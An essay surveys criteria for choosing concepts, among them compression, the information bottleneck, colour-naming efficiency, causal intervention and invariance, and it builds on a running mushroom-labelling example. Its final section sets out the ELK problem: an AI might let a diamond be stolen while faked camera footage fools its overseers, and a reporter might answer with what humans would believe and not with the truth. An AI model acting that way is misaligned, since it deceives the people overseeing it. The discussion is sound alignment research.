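The sender could use fewer bits by picking out the exceptions from a smaller group. All the exceptions to the toxin rule are toxic mushrooms, so the sender only has to pick 100 out of 500, which takes 357 bits. The exceptions to "red" in the illness record are all brown, and picking 100 out of 600 takes 386 bits. The same rule still gives the shorter message in each case. If the sender has to transmit both the labels and the illness record, the shortest message uses both rules and has no exceptions. The learner then has both concepts, but somebody still has to decide which of them "poisonous" should mean.

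Compression can therefore correct the labellers' systematic errors only if the learner compresses something other than their labels. Random mistakes are different, because no short rule reproduces them. For the labellers who knew about the toxin but made about 100 random mistakes, the shortest message is the toxin rule with a list of exceptions.

A learner using MDL keeps a systematic error when describing the error as a rule takes fewer bits than listing the mislabelled examples as exceptions. The shorter the rule, the fewer mislabelled examples this requires. Suppose that adding "unless it is brown" to the toxin rule takes 20 bits. Listing two exceptions among 1,000 mushrooms takes 19 bits, and listing three takes 27. The learner would therefore treat two mislabelled brown mushrooms as noise, but with three or more it would make the mistake part of the concept.

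### When the shortest rule is a shortcut

Even with correct data, the shortest rule that fits the examples may not be the one that produced them. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with strings made of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. A learner shown every string of up to four symbols would see only two that qualify, 01 and 0011. Listing those two may take fewer bits than stating a general rule for comparing the two halves, but a learner that memorised the list would wrongly reject 000111.

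They found a similar failure in small language models trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, with answers modulo 10. One model could read the whole written-out calculation, while the other could read only the subproblem it was working on and received the answers to smaller subproblems as it needed them. Both were almost perfect on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the model that could read everything was right 14.2% of the time and the other 99.6%. Reading the whole calculation had let the first model rely on patterns that held only in the training examples, such as an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer.

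Yang and colleagues also prove that some shortcuts of this kind must fail. Suppose a model that uses the whole input learns a rule shorter than any rule that fits the same examples using the subproblem alone. Then the model answers at least one training subproblem correctly in its original setting but wrongly in isolation. If it answered all of them correctly in isolation, its rule would also fit the examples using the subproblem alone, and so could not be shorter than every rule that does.

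Their remedy was to hide the misleading information, much as being unable to detect colour kept the student from making the mushroom labellers' mistake. This works only if somebody knows in advance which information is irrelevant. Proposals to penalise complexity in a "reporter", a component that reads out what a model knows, also risk rewarding a shortcut.

### "Grue" and the choice of language

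The length of a description also depends on the language, and Goodman's "grue" shows why this matters. Suppose "grue" means green before 2040 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds in 2041.

English speakers will say that the first hypothesis is simpler, since "grue" needs a definition that mentions a date. But another language could have "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words, where bleen things are blue until 2040 and green afterwards. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue until 2040 and bleen afterwards". For them our hypothesis would be the more complicated one, and counting symbols cannot settle which language to use.

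Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, which people have often used in past predictions. I think this describes reasonably well how people choose, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to make simplicity the standard instead of human practice.

The usual mathematical reply is the invariance theorem. Let K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any two universal programming languages U and V, Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the theorem as

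|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof is short. Somebody can write an interpreter for V in U and put it in front of any V program, which then runs in U. The shortest U program is therefore longer than the shortest V program by at most the length of the interpreter, and the same holds in the other direction.

A constant matters less as data accumulate, provided that the data favour one rule. In the illness record, each additional mushroom adds almost half a bit to the length of the description that uses "red". If some odd language made the toxin rule 1,000 bits longer than "red", the toxin rule would still give the shorter total description after about 2,150 mushrooms, but not after only 1,000. For a small concept learned from a few examples, the choice of language can easily outweigh the evidence.

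The problem is worse for "grue", because every emerald examined before 2040 fits both hypotheses equally well. However many we collect before then, the choice depends on which hypothesis is shorter. The theorem limits how much two languages can disagree about those lengths, but it gives no reason to prefer one language over the other.

A better defence of simplicity applies it to everything a learner knows. The learner needs only one language for emeralds, mushrooms and the rest of its experience, so the constant is added only once. A constant of a thousand bits is large relative to the description of one concept but very small relative to a description of the world. This is a good reason to compare whole systems of concepts by length, but it helps much less in choosing between two similar concepts, such as "green" and "grue", that could each have a place in the same system.

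Another difficulty is that no program can compute K for every input. Hu explains that a search can keep finding shorter descriptions but cannot in general show that it has found the shortest. Real learners therefore have to use a particular compressor, and with it a particular language.

### Keeping only what matters

A shorter description doesn't always mean a better concept. Queloz and Beckmann compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler's laws help anyone predict where Mars will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding is having a model of how things in a domain are related, and that compression is a by-product of the predictions the model makes possible.

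The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, builds the purpose of a concept into its score. Unlike the two-part code, it allows a concept to discard information. Let M be the full details of an object, W the category that a concept assigns to it, and U what we want to know about it. The mutual information I(W; U) is the number of bits of uncertainty about U that knowing W removes, or H(U) − H(U|W). The method looks for the way of sorting that minimises

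I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

The first term is the complexity of the concept, meaning how much information its categories carry about the object. The second is how much information those categories preserve about U, and β is the most bits of complexity we will accept for each bit preserved.

For the mushrooms, M is the combination of colour and toxin. The table gives all quantities in bits per mushroom.

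| Way of sorting | Complexity | Preserved about illness | Preserved about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or brown | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Toxic or harmless | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Red toxic, brown toxic, brown harmless | 1.36 | 1 | 0.97 |

If U is illness and β is above 1, the toxin gives the best score of the four. If U is the labels, colour does. The three-way classification never scores best, because it uses at least 0.36 bits on a distinction that is irrelevant to both questions. The bottleneck can therefore be used to rank the four once somebody has specified U, but not to choose U.

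### Colour words

The best evidence that human concepts compress well comes from colour. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues analysed how speakers of English and of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips. They modelled a speaker who has a slightly uncertain impression of a colour and a listener who tries to recover it from a single word. A vocabulary with one word for everything has no complexity but gives the listener no information, while one with a separate word for each chip has the maximum accuracy and complexity. The researchers calculated the best achievable trade-off between these extremes for each value of β, the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity.

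Real languages came close to the optimum, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 when the researchers used an earlier definition of efficiency. These figures leave out 15 languages with too few responses per chip. To check whether any sensible set of colour words would do as well, the researchers made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories along the range of hues. In 93% of the languages, the real system did better than all 39 variants.

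The researchers had to assume how often people need to mention each colour, and they estimated this from the naming data. They reduced the risk of circularity by testing the estimate on languages they had left out of it. Even when they assumed that all colours were equally common, the average shortfall was only 0.24. A more serious discrepancy is that the theory predicts a yellow category at the earliest stage, whereas the languages with the simplest systems mainly distinguish black, white and red.

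*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended this account beyond colour. If everyday concepts are often this efficient, compression gives us little reason to revise them. It also doesn't single out one set of colour words, because languages with very different numbers of categories all lie near the optimum, at slightly different values of β. The accuracy measure also relies on a model of human colour vision, so the result concerns how well people compress what they see.

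Neural networks can arrive at similar systems. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had networks play a game in which one had to signal to another which colour it had been shown. The researchers attribute the efficiency of the resulting words to the use of discrete symbols. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) got the clearest match to human languages by combining communication with repeated learning, in which each generation of networks learns from the last.

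Repeated learning alone can bring a language model's concepts close to the optimum. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave models some colours in numerical form, paired with invented words, and asked them to name all 330 colour chips. A sample of the answers became the examples for the next round. The prompts did not mention colour. Starting from random pairings, four models approached the optimum within about four rounds, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full range of complexity found in human languages. Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 settled on simpler systems. A set of concepts can evidently be close to optimal and still lack distinctions that many people use.

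### Human and model categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about people. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For each item, they obtained embeddings from more than 40 language models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the word inside a model. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters whose members lie close to the cluster's centre.

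The clusters resembled the human categories fairly well. Agreement was about 0.55 at the models' best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models did much worse at reproducing people's judgements of how typical an item is, for instance that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation between human ratings and embedding similarity was below 0.2.

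To measure efficiency, Shani and colleagues added the complexity of a set of categories to its spread:

I(item; category) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its category's centre)

When the categories are equal in size, the first term is the base-2 logarithm of the number of categories, so it is 3 bits for eight categories. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively, while people accept some inefficiency in return for richer and more flexible concepts.

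I do not think the comparison supports that conclusion. The researchers measured distances between the models' own embeddings, and k-means is designed to make those distances small. The people who sorted robins and chairs in the 1970s did not use these embeddings, so their categories would probably have scored worse even if they had been ideal for human purposes. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured efficiency in a space based on human perception and found human categories close to optimal. The two results are compatible because each system of categories looks efficient when measured in a space suited to it, much as "green" and "grue" each look simple in their own language. Shani and colleagues also found no clear correlation between a model's efficiency score and its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

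### Choosing between sets of features

Description length can also help researchers choose among the many ways of dividing a network's activations into features. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train it to use as few features at a time as possible. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. If S of D features are active and each active feature's strength takes B bits to record, then a description needs at most about

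S × (B + log₂ D) bits

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify a feature. For an autoencoder trained on the small language model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, the total is 1,405 bits per token, or word fragment. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one entry active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that this would take 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only about 2,006. That is still more than 1,405, but by a much smaller margin.

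These figures omit the bits needed to store the dictionary, which correspond to the first part of the two-part code. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. It saves 3,971 bits per token, so it makes up for its own size after about 39,000 tokens. A dictionary of every possible text would never make up for its size. The comparison also somewhat favors the autoencoder, which reproduces the activations only approximately.

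One test of the approach compared autoencoders that had the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Those with many active features learned small dots and fragments, and those with very few learned something close to whole digits. The shortest description came from features that resembled pen strokes, which can be reused in different digits. People would probably choose strokes too, although nobody had labelled any in the images.

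Ayonrinde and colleagues also derive a rule for when to split features. Suppose features A and B sometimes occur together. An autoencoder can record the two separately or replace them with three that never overlap: "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting them this way always reduces the number of active features, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough. If each is present 10% of the time and they are independent, splitting lengthens the description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If they instead occur together 8% of the time, splitting shortens it to 0.69 bits.

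Unfortunately, this rule makes the learner in the mushroom example lose its single feature for the toxin, because colour and toxin often go together and splitting gives a shorter description. A hierarchical code restores that feature. Red mushrooms are always toxic, just as birds are always animals, so the learner can record whether a mushroom is toxic and add its colour only if it is.

| Features | Bits per mushroom |
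|---|---|
| "Red" and "toxic", recorded separately | 1.97 |
| "Red and toxic" and "brown and toxic" | 1.44 |
| "Toxic", followed by "red" only for toxic mushrooms | 1.36 |

No code for the mushrooms' colour and toxin content can average less than 1.36 bits, their joint entropy. But a learner that could not use a hierarchy would have settled for the second option. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation instead judges such schemes by how little of the stored information one needs to answer a given set of questions.

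### Adding and merging concepts

A learner also needs to know when its existing concepts are no longer enough. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, represents experiences as vectors and concepts as directions. Whatever the existing directions cannot express is the residual. The learner minimises

(sum of squared residuals) + λ × (number of directions)

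so it adds a direction only when this reduces the squared residuals by more than λ. For example, a learner that has only the horizontal direction cannot express the vertical parts of the experiences (3, 4) and (1, 2). Adding the vertical direction removes 4² + 2² = 20, so the learner adds it if λ is below 20. A new direction that does not reduce the residuals is never worth its cost.

We can treat a record of 1,000 mushrooms as one vector of zeros and ones. A learner whose only concept is "red" has a squared residual of 100 on the illness record, so it will add a direction that accounts for the toxin if λ is below 100. Its residual on the labels is zero, so if it learns from them instead, it will never add that direction, however small λ is.

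Amornbunchornvej argues that imagination can help a learner form concepts by strengthening a residual. If one experience leaves a squared residual of 4, imagining it twice more raises the total to 12, which may be enough to exceed λ. This seems to me a flaw in the score rather than a benefit of imagination, because the learner has no new evidence. A true description length would hardly increase, since "the same again, twice" takes very few bits.

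In Hu's proposal, each new piece of experience goes to the existing concept that allows the shortest description of it. As this continues, concepts expand, shrink, split and merge. Hu's example of a merger is the morning star and the evening star, which ancient Greek astronomers named separately before they recognised a single object, now called Venus. One orbit predicts both sets of appearances, so two separate accounts use more bits than necessary. Hu also mentions Pluto, which astronomers instead separated from the planets. After they had found many icy bodies in similar orbits, it was arguably shorter to describe Pluto as one of them than as an unusual planet, but they still put the definition of "planet" to a vote.

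## Is the better concept the one that predicts what interventions will do?

Description length ranks concepts by how well they fit the data a learner already has. But people often want a concept because they plan to change something, and the data may contain no example of that change. The criterion of counterfactual predictive power ranks concepts by how well they predict the results of interventions, in which somebody sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value.

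### Seeing a colour and painting it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, an ideal intervention can affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. Randomised trials are the standard example, since chance decides who gets the treatment. On the interventionist account of causation, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability.

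Let P(ill | red) be the chance that a mushroom found to be red makes its eater ill, and P(ill | do(red)) the same chance for a mushroom picked at random and painted red. All 400 red mushrooms contain the toxin, so the first probability is 1. Half of all the mushrooms contain it, and paint doesn't change that, so the second is 0.5.

| Mushroom | Chance of the label "poisonous" | Chance of illness |
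|---|---|---|
| Found red | 100% | 100% |
| Found brown | 0% | 17% |
| Picked at random and painted red | 100% | 50% |
| Picked at random and painted brown | 0% | 50% |
| Picked at random, toxin removed | 40% | 0% |

Painting a mushroom changes its label without affecting illness, while removing its toxin prevents illness without changing the label. If somebody repainted every red mushroom brown and every brown one red, the rule "red mushrooms cause illness" would go from being right about 900 mushrooms to being right about only 100. The toxin rule would still be right about all 1,000.

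The illness record already favoured the toxin rule over the colour rule, but only because it included 100 brown toxic mushrooms. Without them, colour and toxin would coincide in all 900 remaining cases. Both rules would fit the record perfectly and have descriptions of about the same length, and more mushrooms of the same kinds wouldn't help to distinguish them. Painting one red mushroom brown and eating it would show which rule is right.

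### Stability, specificity and the right level of detail

Many variables pass the interventionist test for causation but make poor concepts. The philosopher James Woodward has proposed further criteria for choosing among them, and *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) defends two of these, stability and proportionality, against critics.

A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets and environments, so the concept "smoker" is useful in all these settings. Some relationships hold only over a limited range. The force of a spring is proportional to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks.

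A cause is specific if its different settings produce different effects. Woodward's example is a radio. The on-off switch has two positions, so it can determine at most 1 bit of what comes out of the speaker. If the radio is on and can receive 16 stations, the tuning dial can determine 4 bits. For a listener who wants a particular programme, the concept of frequency is therefore more useful than the concept of being switched on.

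Proportionality concerns the level of detail. A concept should capture all the differences in the cause that matter to the effect, but it need not capture any others. In a standard example, a pigeon that pecks at red targets and no others sees a scarlet one and pecks. The scarlet colour caused the pecking, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. But someone who knew only this would not expect the pigeon to peck at other shades of red, so "red" is the better concept here.

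Critics object that this criterion would always favor the finest level of detail, because that level answers the most questions about what would have happened had things been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry replies with the example of smoking. Any single carcinogen in smoke accounts for only a small share of lung cancers, while smoking accounts for most of them. Woodward also points out that extra detail can be unnecessary. The pressure of a thin gas depends almost entirely on quantities such as its temperature and volume, so someone who knows these doesn't need the positions of the molecules to predict the pressure.

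The right level of detail also depends on the effect. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock imagines hanging a 32-pound picture on a hook that can hold 20 pounds. Whether the picture falls depends only on whether it weighs more than 20 pounds. But the cost of shipping it and whether one person can lift it depend on its weight in other ways, so a single variable for weight in pounds is more useful overall. Woodward largely agrees, and adds that we should probably apply proportionality to whole groups of variables instead of one variable at a time.

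Some concepts predict the effects of interventions badly because there is more than one way to set them. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical example in which researchers measure total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. The total is "medium" when one is high and the other low. If a treatment produces a medium total by raising HDL and lowering LDL, the chance of heart disease is 10%. If it does the opposite, the chance is 80%. Their figures imply that about 61% of people who already have a medium total have heart disease, but this correct statistic is a bad forecast for either treatment. A randomised trial would not necessarily reveal the problem, because testing one drug would not show that another drug producing the same total would have a different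 effect on heart disease.

### Finding the cause in an image

These examples begin with variables that somebody has already named, but a learner given only pixels has to construct its variables first. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) showed how experiments can guide that construction.

In the main example, a perceiver, which could be a person, an animal or a neuron, responds to black-and-white images. A horizontal bar in the image makes the response more likely. A vertical bar has no effect, but it is correlated with the response because a hidden variable causes both. For illustration, suppose the baseline chance of a response is 10%, a horizontal bar adds 40 percentage points, and the hidden variable adds 30. Each is present half the time, independently of the other.

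| Image | Chance of response when the image occurs naturally | Chance of response when an experimenter inserts the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical bar only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal bar only | 50% | 65% |
| Both bars | 80% | 65% |

Inserting a vertical bar doesn't change the hidden variable, so the last column averages over its two values. Chalupka and colleagues put two images in the same observational class if a response is equally probable when the images occur naturally, and in the same causal class if it is equally probable when an experimenter inserts them. Here the four observational classes combine into two causal classes: images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

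Their Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises this result. For almost all sets of probabilities, each causal class consists of one or more whole observational classes. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. An exception would arise if the hidden variable added 40 points instead of 30. An image with only a vertical bar and one with only a horizontal bar would then both have a 50% chance of a response, so they would share an observational class despite having different effects.

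The theorem greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, but a researcher who knows the observational classes needs to test only one image from each, or four in this example. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) applies the same idea to cases where researchers have to construct both the cause and the effect from fine detail. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous quantities by dividing them into bins.

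This criterion can select a different concept than compression does. Chalupka and colleagues prove that the lowest-entropy summary of everything an image reveals about the response has to distinguish all the observational classes. With the numbers above, that takes 2 bits. Someone who wants to change the response by editing the image needs to know only whether there is a horizontal bar, which takes 1 bit.

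The researchers tested the method on simulated data of this kind. They trained a small network to recognise the causal classes and used it to search for the smallest change that would move an image from one class to the other. At first, almost 40% of the altered images failed to have the intended effect. The researchers added these images, labelled with their true responses, to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds the failure rate was about 6%, and the system was adding and removing horizontal bars but not vertical ones.

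Human annotators then judged whether altered pictures of handwritten digits showed a particular digit. The network made fewer errors in later rounds, but its changes became larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 requires changing whole strokes.

The outcome in the digit experiment was what people said, so the method could at best discover what makes people say "0". If we used it on the mushroom labellers, it would correctly identify redness as the visual cause of the label "poisonous". Interventions therefore don't remove systematic errors when the outcome is a human judgement. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of a barometer. Moving its needle doesn't change the weather, but it may well change whether somebody packs an umbrella.

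### Comparing environments instead of experimenting

Many experiments are expensive, and some would require poisoning people. Observations from a single setting are a poor substitute for experiments. Spirtes and Scheines point out that if two linearly related quantities may have hidden common causes, any correlation between them is compatible with one having an effect of any size on the other. Researchers can instead collect observations in several environments and look for relationships that hold in all of them.

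Suppose a learner can see and smell mushrooms but cannot test them for the toxin. Half of the mushrooms in every forest are toxic, and a bitter smell identifies them with 80% accuracy everywhere. Red colour identifies them with 90% accuracy in one forest and 80% in another. A learner limited to one clue and maximising average accuracy across these two forests would choose colour. It would do badly in a third forest where most red mushrooms are harmless.

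Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a method for avoiding this. Let Φ be a function that extracts features from the input, w a classifier that uses those features, and R_e the average loss in environment e. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives the objective as

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all w′ in every environment e

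The same classifier must be the best one for those features in every environment. Smell passes this test, but colour fails because the best classifier would be 90% confident in one forest and 80% in the other. Since this problem is hard to solve exactly, researchers usually use an approximation, IRMv1. It adds a penalty that grows when a small adjustment to the classifier would reduce its loss in any one environment.

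IRM's results have been disappointing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 study of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, in which IRM did little better than ordinary training. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit to spurious features. The paper reports better results from extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments, which in effect makes those environments more varied.

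Better optimisation cannot help if the environments are badly chosen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a spurious feature will also look invariant if the environments do not vary in the right respects. If colour had been equally accurate in both forests, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it. A method can also select features that are invariant only because they contain no useful information.

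A feature can be perfectly invariant without being a cause. The bitter smell is an effect of the toxin, so washing it off would not make a mushroom safe. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that invariance criteria do not explicitly rely on a causal model, although researchers often use one to justify them.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a related method that looks for a predictor with the same error in every environment. The problem shows up in a simple model where x₁ causes y and y causes x₂:

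y = x₁ + noise
x₂ = y + noise

If we predict y as b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, the average squared error is

(1 − b₁ − b₂)² σ₁² + (1 − b₂)² σ_y² + b₂² σ₂²

where σ₁² is the variance of x₁, and σ_y² and σ₂² are the variances of the noise in y and x₂. Suppose that only σ₂ differs between environments. The error can be constant only if b₂ is 0, and the best choice for b₁ is then 1, so the method relies on the cause. If only σ_y differs, b₂ has to be 1 and the best b₁ is 0, so the method relies entirely on the effect. If both differ, no predictor has a constant error. The feature that the method selects therefore depends on what happened to vary.

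Training for invariance on human labels would also reinforce the labellers' mistake. They call red mushrooms poisonous in every forest, so colour is a perfectly invariant predictor of their labels, while the toxin is not, because its relation to colour changes from forest to forest. Using labellers who make different mistakes in different places could help, for example if some went by colour and others by size. Varied environments can also help to identify latent variables, which matters for whether different learners must arrive at the same concepts.

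### What a robust agent must have learned

Invariance methods try to make a learner robust to changes, whereas Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what a learner must know if it is already robust. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measured decisions by regret, which is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the agent's policy.

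The idea of the proof is to recover the model by watching how the agent's decisions change. Imagine an agent that has to decide whether to eat a mushroom without inspecting it. A harmless mushroom is worth 1 and a toxic one costs 2. If the chance of toxin is p, the expected value of eating is

(1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

A perfect agent therefore eats when p is below 1/3. Now we tell the agent that someone has removed the toxin from a random share q of the mushrooms. The chance of toxin becomes (1 − q)p. If the agent starts eating once q exceeds 1/3, we can infer that (1 − 1/3)p = 1/3, so half of the mushrooms were originally toxic.

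Next, we tell the agent that somebody has painted all the original mushrooms brown. An agent that confused seeing that a mushroom is brown with making it brown would estimate the chance of toxin at 1/6 and start eating. The true chance is still 1/2, so it would lose an average of 0.5 per mushroom, compared with 0 for refusing. An agent whose regret is below 0.5 in every such case cannot be making that mistake. Richens and Everitt prove that one can use many mixtures of interventions to recover the causal relations and probabilities for all the variables that influence the agent's utility.

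If the agent is not perfect, the recovered model is only approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal relations may be impossible to detect. The researchers tested 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and confirmed that the model's accuracy depends on regret. They also proved a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

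The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of interventions, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. Some finely tuned environments are exceptions to the theorem. The agent's decision also must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This last assumption holds for classification but not for most tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes such an extension. Giving the agent a description of each intervention doesn't weaken the result, since coping with unknown interventions is at least as hard.

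The theorem does not imply that ordinary training produces a causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data are compatible with several. For example, data on how often X and Y occur together are generally not enough to determine which causes the other.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent learns the concept we want, because the recovered model covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. An agent rewarded for matching the mushroom labels needs to know that colour affects the labels, but it can ignore the toxin no matter how robust the agent becomes. If its reward depended on illness instead, it would have to learn about the toxin.

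### Causes in the world and causes in the model

When Richens and Everitt conclude that an agent has learned a causal model, they mean that its policy contains the same information as one. Their theorem does not locate a concept in the agent's activations. Researchers who study the insides of networks often ask whether changing an internal feature changes the network's output, which is a different causal question.

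A concept can pass either test without passing the other. Suppose a network trained on the mushroom labels represents both colour and toxin but uses only colour to answer.

| Feature | Does editing it inside the network change the answer? | Does changing the property in a mushroom change who falls ill? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | No |
| Toxic | No | Yes |

An engineer who edits the "red" feature and sees the answer change learns how the classifier works, but finding out what makes mushrooms dangerous requires changing the mushrooms. Conversely, showing that the toxin causes illness gives no evidence that the network uses its "toxic" feature, even if a probe can read that feature.

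Sometimes a feature both affects a model's output and corresponds to a cause in the world. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in training. The representation therefore had a causal effect on the output, and it corresponded to a cause in the game because the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal.

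### Where the criterion runs out

The main practical weakness of counterfactual predictive power is that people cannot always carry out the right intervention. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to change one feature of an image without changing another. If boiling the mushroom were the only way to remove the toxin, and it also destroyed a second poison, the experiment would not show which poison had caused the illness. The experimenter would have to assume that the second poison was harmless or find another way to test it.

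Interventions also cannot distinguish some concepts that differ. For example, no experiment before 2040 can tell "green" from "grue". Other concepts are not causal. Three children cannot share 23 strawberries equally without cutting any, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry discusses the view that the explanation is mathematical. We can change the number of strawberries, but no intervention could make 23 divisible by three. A criterion based on interventions therefore helps little in choosing a definition of divisibility.

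The ranking also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines change the figures so that a medium total gives a 30% chance of heart disease whichever component is high. Total cholesterol is then a good concept for predicting the effect of treatment on heart disease. But HDL also affects another disease, whose probability is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. For that disease, the effect of setting the total to medium is as ambiguous as before.

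People therefore have to choose the outcomes before experiments can rank the concepts, and a poor choice can produce a concept that predicts very well but is useless or harmful. Suppose a health department wants to prevent mushroom poisoning but records only the number of people who phone to report it. Disconnecting the phone line would reduce that number to zero. Experiments would show that "has a working phone line" perfectly predicts the effect of this intervention, but just as many people would fall ill.

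## Can a model's own knowledge serve as the standard instead of human answers?

The health department in the phone-line example could not tell from the number of calls that people were still getting sick. A model that predicted the calls accurately might do better, because it would need to represent the disconnected line to predict that the calls would stop. Its activations would then contain a fact missing from the department's records. A model's knowledge here means the information that makes its predictions accurate. If people could read out this knowledge, they could use it instead of labellers' answers to decide how a concept applies to a new case.

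### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this problem, often shortened to ELK. Its example is an imaginary AI that runs a high-security building to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the best ratings. Some of these actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow. They might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the footage would still look fine.

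A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly must represent the tampering in some way. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to have it imitate human labels on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers harder cases correctly.

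Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the building. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

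| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | No | Yes |

The first two rows represent the training cases. Both reporters answer them correctly, so they have the same loss. The third row would distinguish the reporters, but people can judge it only from the footage. If they labelled this case, they would write "yes", and the simulator would have the lower loss. Similarly, only the labels of the brown toxic mushrooms distinguish "red" from "contains the toxin", and those labels fit "red" better.

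### Penalising the wrong reporter

Since the labels cannot separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that depends on how a reporter works. Training would then minimise the loss plus the penalty. They tested each proposed penalty by trying to describe a possible situation in which it would favour the simulator. Even an unlikely situation counted, because they wanted a method that would work in the worst case.

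A penalty on complexity would favour the translator over the simulator only for some predictors. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms into human ones, and the size of that dictionary depends on the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes a billion bits to describe. The translator might take a million bits for a predictor that represents people and furniture, and ten billion for one that represents only atoms. The penalty would favour the translator in the first case and the simulator in the second. As with "grue", the ranking depends on the language, which in this case is the predictor's.

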